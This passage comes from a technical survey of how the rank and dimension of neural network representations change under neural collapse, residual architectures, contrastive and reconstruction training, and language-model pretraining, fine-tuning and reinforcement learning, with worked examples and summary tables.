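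Experiments on real images show both outcomes. Súkeník and colleagues attached five plain layers to a ResNet-20 image classifier and trained it with weight decay on all the weights. The class means in the third of these layers had a rank of 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. Collapse would give a rank of 10 in this network, which has no biases. However, the CIFAR-10 result required a weight decay of 0.08, 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used on the same dataset.

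### Residual connections change the answer

A year later, the same three researchers proved a result in the opposite direction. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) shows that the solutions with the lowest regularised loss come closer to collapse as the number of blocks grows. ResNets are image classifiers with a residual stream like a transformer's. Both kinds of network use LayerNorm, which centres each activation vector and rescales it to a standard length.

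The difference arises because keeping a direction adds more to the weight penalty in a plain network than in a residual one. A plain layer has to multiply every direction it keeps by a non-zero weight, so each extra direction adds to the penalty in every layer. A residual block adds its output to its input, so it passes everything on unchanged when its weights are zero. Suppose a network has to multiply one number by 2.718. Ten plain layers can each use a weight of 1.105, and their squared weights add up to 12.2. Ten residual blocks can do the same with weights of 0.105, and their squared weights add up to 0.11. With 100 layers, the totals are 102 for the plain network and 0.01 for the residual one.

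| | Theorems favouring lower rank | Theorem favouring collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Final layers | Plain stack | Residual blocks with LayerNorm |
| Cost of keeping an extra direction | Paid in every layer | Close to zero in a deep network |
| Input to these layers | Free to take any value | Computed from actual data |
| Depth required | Two to five matrices, depending on the model | Limit of many blocks |

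The theorems therefore describe different networks and do not contradict each other. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* points out that most of the networks in the original study of collapse had residual connections, and that VGG, which has none, collapsed least. This fits the explanation, although the architectures differ in other ways.

The 2025 theorem also leaves out an important case, standard transformers trained with constant weight decay. It allows constant weight decay when each MLP block has one weight matrix, but standard transformers have two per block. For two matrices, the theorem requires weight decay to become weaker as the network gets deeper, except in the last layer. Súkeník and colleagues show that this condition is necessary, because some datasets do not lead to collapse with constant weight decay.

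A theorem about the best solution also doesn't show that training will reach it, so the researchers trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. Deeper networks generally ended training closer to collapse.

### Loss of rank in earlier layers

Compression can begin well before the final layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations at every layer of several image classifiers. At each layer, they also counted the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix that exceeded 0.1% of the largest.

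In VGG-19, a plain network with 19 layers, a probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers called the remaining layers the tunnel. Accuracy hardly improved there, but the rank fell to about the number of classes. In an MLP with 13 layers, the tunnel began at layer 5, and making the MLP deeper lengthened the tunnel without changing where it began. In VGG-19, the rank of the later layers fell within the first 75 training steps, so this loss of rank does not depend on training past zero error.

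The tunnel also discarded information useful for other tasks. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy on these new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. This is a correlation across layers, so it doesn't show that low rank itself causes the drop in accuracy.

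The effect was already weaker in ResNets in the 2023 experiments. On CIFAR-100, a probe needed 30 of ResNet-34's 34 layers to reach 98% of the final accuracy. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025), limits the claim further. Ordinary ResNets needed their full depth to reach 99% of their final accuracy. A tunnel appeared when the researchers raised the softmax temperature, a number that divides the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

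A high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal at first, so the network has to make its scores much larger. It does this fastest by aligning the strongest directions of successive layers, so a few directions come to dominate the activations. Low-rank activations also limit the rank of the next layer's gradient, which makes it harder for other directions to recover.

The table compares the two settings. Rank refers to the rank of the class scores. The last two columns show the percentage by which a probe on new data performs worse at the final layer than at the best layer.

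| Network and training data | Rank, ordinary | Rank, high temperature | Drop on new data, ordinary | Drop on new data, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 59 | 19% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

Final layers can therefore have the full C − 1 dimensions and still work almost as well on new data as the best layer. The rank of the scores does not fully predict the drop, because in the first row the rank stayed at 9 while the drop nearly doubled.

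A gradual process may also cause a sharp fall in a counted rank. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives how the ratio of within-class to between-class variance changes with depth. In the paper's model, every layer reduces the ratio by the same factor. When the layers are wide, the total reduction depends on the number of layers divided by their width, so doubling both leaves it about the same.

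Suppose each within-class direction starts with 5% of the variance of the strongest direction, and each layer halves this share. After five layers the share is 0.16%, so a rank count with a cut-off of 0.1% still includes all of these directions. The sixth layer reduces the share to 0.08%, and the counted rank drops in one step to C − 1.

The derivation assumes linear layers and data in which all classes are equally similar to one another. In trained linear networks with 16 layers, the ratio fell more slowly than predicted at first, then at the predicted rate. In a small nonlinear network, within-class variance shrank more in the deeper layers than the theory predicted.

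### Regression and the dimension of the target

When a network predicts numbers instead of classes, the dimension of its late-layer activations depends on the number of independent targets rather than the number of classes. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained networks to predict a person's age from a photograph (one target), the speed and steering angle of a simulated car (two), and the movements of simulated robots (two or three). In the last few layers, almost all the variance lay in a subspace with as many dimensions as there were targets. A linear map from these layers predicted the targets about as well as the full network.

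If the targets depend on one another, the rank of the features follows the rank of the targets rather than their number. One dataset has four targets, all measurements of the running time of the same computation, which are so closely related that they amount to one. The later layers of an MLP 256 units wide trained on this dataset had the same stable rank as the targets. The same happened in an MLP 1,024 units wide trained on ten synthetic targets of rank 2.

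Weight decay was necessary for the full effect. On the driving data, a network with a weight decay of 0.005 collapsed, while networks with 0.0005 or less kept substantial variance outside the target subspace. The networks with weaker decay still had low training and test errors, so good predictions do not require low-rank features. As in the derivation for two linear layers, the output layer can map the extra directions to zero. On synthetic data, very strong weight decay produced low-rank features but made the predictions worse.

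### Test data, many classes and language models

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse of activations on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images. Activations for new images can therefore vary in more than C − 1 directions.

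Stronger collapse also does not guarantee better performance. In the original study, training past zero error raised test accuracy in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where a DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data coincided with worse results on test data or new tasks.

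A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions. ResNet-34's final feature layer has 512 dimensions, so it cannot form the simplex for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which needs 999. In the temperature experiments by Masarczyk and colleagues, the network's class scores had a rank of 512, the highest possible. With this many classes, the layer's width limits the rank more tightly than the labels do.

Next-token prediction is a more extreme case, since a language model's vocabulary is usually far larger than its width. The targets also differ from those in image classification. Súkeník and colleagues note that the same context can have many continuations, and that neural collapse should not be expected in this setting. Two contexts that are both followed by "the" may differ greatly in which other words are likely. If a model merged their activations, it would have to give both the same probabilities,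 which would raise its loss. Within-class variation therefore helps lower the loss in language modelling, but not in image classification.

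## How self-supervised and reconstruction-trained representations compare

The effect of training without labels on dimension depends on the objective. Matching two views of an image can eliminate directions, reconstruction favours the directions that carry most of the input's variance, and next-token prediction makes effective rank fall, rise and fall again during training. In image models, better representations tend to have a higher effective rank but a lower intrinsic dimension. This is possible because a curved shape described by few coordinates can spread over many linear dimensions.

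### How view matching loses dimensions

View-matching methods make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train a network to give both copies similar outputs. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same output, so these methods also need a way to prevent that. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR do so by pushing the outputs for different images apart.

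Contrastive training stops the outputs from shrinking to a single point, but they can still fill only some of the available dimensions, a problem called dimensional collapse. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of its 128 outputs on held-out images. Some of the eigenvalues were almost zero.

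They explain one cause with a single linear layer, z = Wx. For very small training steps, the contrastive loss changes the weights according to

dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ_images − Σ_views

Σ_images measures how much different images vary in each direction, and Σ_views measures how much two views of the same image differ. Both count pairs more heavily if the network still confuses them. As long as X stays fixed, the weights along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue x change in proportion to e^(xt). If the variance along that eigenvector is 1 between images and 1.5 between views, x is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the weights along it shrink to 0.7% of their starting size after 10 units of time.

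For example, if random recolouring changes an image's hue more than hue differs between images, the network would learn to ignore hue, and its representation would lose that direction. This loss can be intended, because people choose the alterations to make the network ignore such changes. But it is a problem when a later task depends on hue.

Dimensions can also disappear when the alterations are weak, if the network has at least two layers. This happens because stacked linear layers make large singular values grow proportionally faster than small ones, an effect Jing had earlier used to lower the rank of an autoencoder's code. For two layers, the growth equation given earlier is dσ/dt = 2σg. In contrastive training g is σx, where x is again the strength of X along that direction, so the ratio between two singular values grows even when their directions have the same x. If they start at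 0.01 and 0.0025, the second has reached only 0.0033 when the first reaches 1. With a single layer, the first would have stayed four times as large as the second.

SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a projector, a small network that follows the main network (the encoder) and is discarded after training. Jing and colleagues found that the encoder's output collapsed when they trained without a projector, but not when they trained with one. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) links the projector's collapse to the strength and number of the input alterations. It also shows that the projector can keep more of its rank if the encoder confines the effects of those alterations to a few directions.

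Other methods, such as VICReg, counteract the collapse directly. Mordacq and colleagues describe VICReg as adding two terms to the loss that matches views. One pushes the variance of every output towards 1 and the other pushes the covariance between different outputs towards 0, which together favour a flat spectrum.

### What reconstruction and next-token prediction preserve

Reconstruction training favours the features that account for most of the pixel variance. In photographs of dogs, those may be features of the background, which a dog-breed classifier could discard.

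In masked reconstruction, a network predicts hidden patches of an image from the visible ones, so information about the visible patches lowers the loss only if it helps predict the hidden ones.

A language model has to distinguish contexts with different likely continuations. But it can discard details that don't help predict what comes next, whereas an autoencoder for text would have to keep them.

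Preserving more information does not guarantee a higher effective rank. If a few directions carry most of the variance in the input, a network that reproduces the input may have the same imbalance in its activations.

### Early comparisons between training tasks

Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, trained the same image network on four label-free tasks: reconstructing the image (autoencoding), identifying how nine patches had been shuffled (jigsaw), treating every image as its own class (instance discrimination), and choosing which of four angles an image had been turned by (rotation).

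The table gives the percentage of variance in the first few principal components, averaged over datasets that range from photographs to microscope images. It gives this percentage for each network's features at two sizes, produced by different degrees of pooling.

| Feature size | Components | Autoencoder | Jigsaw | Instance discrimination | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 67 | 53 | 43 | 33 |
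| 256 | 3 | 79 | 78 | 56 | 60 |
| 256 | 10 | 89 | 92 | 79 | 82 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 47 | 29 | 35 | 15 |
| 4,096 | 10 | 72 | 63 | 61 | 46 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 94 | 87 | 88 | 80 |

The autoencoder had the strongest first component at both sizes. At the larger size, its variance was the most concentrated throughout, while the rotation network's was the most spread out.

Wallace and Hariharan had expected the rotation task to produce low-dimensional features because it has only four possible answers. Under full neural collapse, the features for four classes would span just three dimensions, but the first three principal components held only 60% of the variance in the 256-dimensional features. This may be because the researchers used no weight decay and stopped once training accuracy reached 98%, whereas neural collapse develops when training continues well beyond that point.

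The more spread-out representation was not always more useful. Training a network to detect rotation gave the highest accuracy on three of the four groups of datasets, but on biological images it gave lower accuracy than leaving the weights random. Tissue samples have no natural upright position, so a network learns little about them by detecting rotation.

These variance curves do not include a network trained with labels. *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied the TwoNN estimator of intrinsic dimension to 28 image networks, 25 trained without labels and three with them. Among the three trained with labels, lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy. Across all 28, intrinsic dimension and accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12.

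Lu and colleagues suggest that a network trained without labels needs some complexity to hold enough information about the images. To test this, they also measured how learnable each representation was by clustering the activations and checking how often a point's nearest neighbour belonged to the same cluster. Learnability alone correlated with accuracy at 0.74, and adding intrinsic dimension raised the correlation to 0.92. This suggests that among equally learnable representations, those with a higher intrinsic dimension were more accurate.

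The 28 networks differed in architecture and length of training, so the study cannot isolate the effect of labels. A controlled comparison would train one architecture on the same images three times, once with labels, once by view matching and once by masked reconstruction, then apply the same measures of dimension to each network.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) compares vision transformers trained by view matching and by reconstruction, but it measures the similarity of their representations instead of their dimension. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Two view-matching networks, MoCo and DINO, had very similar final representations. MAE, which reconstructs masked patches, was as similar to those two as to BEiT, another masked-reconstruction network. The representations therefore do not fall neatly into groups by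 training method.

CKA is also a poor guide to dimension. The example spectrum in the section on measurement has one variance of 100 and a hundred of 1. If every direction except the strongest is deleted, the effective rank computed from eigenvalues falls from 20 to 1, but linear CKA between the original and reduced activations is still 0.995.

### Higher effective rank, lower intrinsic dimension

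Two later studies looked for measures to identify good image representations without labels, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) found that higher effective rank goes with better performance, while Mordacq and colleagues found that lower intrinsic dimension does.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five view-matching methods, varying settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms. They computed the effective rank of each projector's output from its singular values, then trained a linear probe on each encoder's output to classify images. Within each method, networks with a higher effective rank generally had more accurate probes on ImageNet and other datasets. The pattern was similar when they replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network or a nearest-neighbour classifier.

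Garrido and colleagues base their argument that rank should matter on Cover's theorem, which implies that a linear classifier can fit training labels better when its inputs have a higher rank. But they describe high rank as necessary, not sufficient, for good performance. Among VICReg networks tested on photographs of cars, the one with the highest rank was not the most accurate. They also advise comparing rank only between networks trained with the same method, because other factors affect performance too.

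Mordacq and colleagues instead compared 33 published networks, including ones that learn to match images with captions. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representation each probe receives, using the minimum-spanning-tree estimator. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and probe accuracy was about −0.8. In a direct comparison of the two measures on ImageNet, the correlation with probe accuracy was −0.74 for intrinsic dimension and +0.49 for effective rank.

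They also followed a DINO network through training. Effective rank rose while intrinsic dimension fell, so both trends can occur in the same network.

A small example shows how. Suppose each image has two coordinates, one for its content, t, and one for its lighting, a, and the random alterations change only the lighting. A network that outputs (t, a) uses two linear dimensions and has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Now suppose training changes the output to a scaled version of the curve from the section on measurement:

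√2 (cos t, sin t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

The lighting no longer affects the output, so two views of an image match exactly. Every entry has a variance of 1 and no two entries are correlated, so all three terms of the VICReg loss are at their minimum. The effective rank has risen from at most 2 to 100, while the intrinsic dimension has fallen from 2 to 1. Matching views removes coordinates, and the variance and covariance terms spread the remaining ones over more linear dimensions.

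Either measure can help choose training settings. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the networks that Mordacq and colleagues selected by highest effective rank or lowest intrinsic dimension, and the range of accuracies among all the candidates. I-JEPA trains a network to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

| Method and architecture | Range of accuracy | Highest effective rank | Lowest intrinsic dimension |
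|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1% | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 48.4–69.1% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
| I-JEPA, medium-sized vision transformer | 49.0–66.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% |

Effective rank worked best for VICReg, whose loss directly rewards a flat spectrum. Intrinsic dimension had the largest advantage for I-JEPA.

### What the correlations do not prove

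Neither correlation shows that changing a representation's dimension would improve it. Pure noise could have full effective rank, and identical outputs for every image would have an intrinsic dimension of zero, but both would be useless as representations.

Mordacq and colleagues expect low intrinsic dimension to help because a classifier's test error has a bound proportional to N^(−1/d), for N training examples and intrinsic dimension d. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 for d = 10 and 0.50 for d = 20. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a network with a higher dimension can still have a lower error.

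The 33 networks also differ in size, training data and method. A better training recipe could raise accuracy and lower intrinsic dimension without one causing the other. Networks trained to match images with captions departed most from the trend. Effective rank is also hard to compare across networks of different widths, because a wider network has more outputs and can therefore reach a higher value.

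Lu and colleagues found a near-zero correlation for intrinsic dimension, which is another reason for caution. They used TwoNN instead of the spanning tree, measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and studied an older set of networks. Applying both estimators to both sets of networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the estimator or the networks. Schulte and Rügamer's criticism suggests that the estimates may also reflect how variance spreads at a particular scale instead of the true number of coordinates.

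### Rank during language-model pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of language model activations at many points during pretraining, using OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran about 15,000 passages of web text through the model, recorded the final-layer activation of each passage's last token, and computed effective rank from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix.

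The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases. It dropped quickly at the start, while the learning rate was still increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold before falling again. OLMo-2-7B seemed to go through a further rise and fall later. The same phases appeared in intermediate layers, on other datasets and in smaller Pythia models.

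To find out what the models were learning in each phase, the researchers compared them with a simple predictor that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts whatever followed that run there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 72% of these runs were at most four tokens long. The Pythia models' predictions agreed most closely with this predictor's near the end of the phase in which rank grew. Most of their improvement on TriviaQA came afterwards, as rank fell.

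Li and colleagues conclude that models first learn short sequences and later learn to combine information over longer contexts. The timing fits this account, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Across training checkpoints, accuracy on the SciQ science questions correlated negatively with effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model), whereas in image networks the correlation was positive. SciQ accuracy improved both while rank was growing and later while it was falling, so its correlation with rank may be negative mainly because more of the checkpoints come from the later phase. Comparing checkpoints from one training run also differs from comparing finished networks with different settings.

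### A toy explanation of the three phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a linear model trained with cross-entropy loss. One matrix turns the input into features, and a second turns the features into a score for each class, which plays the part of a token in the vocabulary. Under certain starting conditions, gradient descent changes each singular value σᵢ of both matrices at a speed of

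|dσᵢ/dt| = η |gᵢ| σᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures how strongly the current prediction errors act along that direction. Early in training, the commonest classes determine the largest possible gᵢ.

The model therefore separates common classes first, and the main directions of the two matrices line up. It then spreads the features out to make its predictions for these classes more confident, which raises the effective rank. Rare classes separate last. By then no dimensions are unused, so the model encodes the new distinctions mostly along directions that are already strong, and the effective rank falls. For example, if two equal eigenvalues shift to a ratio of 4 to 1, the effective rank drops from 2 to 1.65.

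If every singular value grew by the same percentage, their shares of the total would stay the same, and so would the rank. The rank falls only if the strong directions grow by a larger percentage than the weak ones, which requires them to have a larger gᵢ as well as larger singular values.

The final fall in effective rank disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had about as many feature dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. In each case, effective rank kept growing or levelled off.

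Real language models meet both required conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the final layer. But the toy model has linear features and assumes orthogonal inputs. A byte-level language model would test the explanation more directly. It has only about 256 possible next tokens, fewer than its width, so there should be no final fall in rank if the explanation is correct.

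### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on examples of good responses, on preferences between responses, and on tasks whose answers a program can check. Li and colleagues measured effective rank through these stages in Tülu 3.1, which the research institute AI2 built from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Stage | Training signal | Effective rank |
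|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The tokens of a model response | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Which of two responses people preferred | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Whether an answer passes an automatic check | Falls |

Li and colleagues point out that the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with a single negative example, and suggest that this explains the rise. The comparison is useful, but it cannot explain why there was a rise rather than a fall, because contrastive training can also eliminate dimensions, as happened with SimCLR.

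The fall in rank during reinforcement learning coincided with less varied answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. A model that concentrates on a few approaches will often succeed quickly, but extra attempts help it less. The experiment does not show that the lower rank caused these changes.

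Fine-tuning can also lower the effective rank of the activations. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series by predicting which of 1,024 bins the next value would fall into. The average effective rank over the model's 28 layers, computed from covariance eigenvalues, fell from about 50 to 27 on time series and from about 165 to 25 on ordinary text. The model also became much worse at predicting text.

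On time series, effective rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones, which the average doesn't show. A randomly initialized version lost rank in nearly every layer, and its average fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps. Roger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the pretrained model reuses structure it already has, while the random one must first compress its activations.

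### Does supervision lower rank?

Supervision does not always lower rank. Supervised fine-tuning raised it in Tülu, while training without class labels lowered it at two points in language-model pretraining and can eliminate dimensions in view matching.

This is partly because "supervised" covers very different targets. A classifier only has to distinguish its classes, whereas supervised fine-tuning of a language model uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. The rotation task is self-supervised but has only four targets.

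A rule based on the number of targets, where training signals with fewer possible values lower the rank, fits only some of these cases. It fits image classifiers with few classes, and it fits reinforcement learning if the check returns only "correct" or "incorrect". But the rank rose under DPO, even though each comparison also has only two outcomes, and the rotation network kept more dimensions than its four targets required.

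The Tülu results come from a single sequence of training stages, each of which used its own data and started from the previous stage's model. Training a separate copy of the same starting model with each method, on the same prompts, would show how much of the change in rank comes from the training signal.
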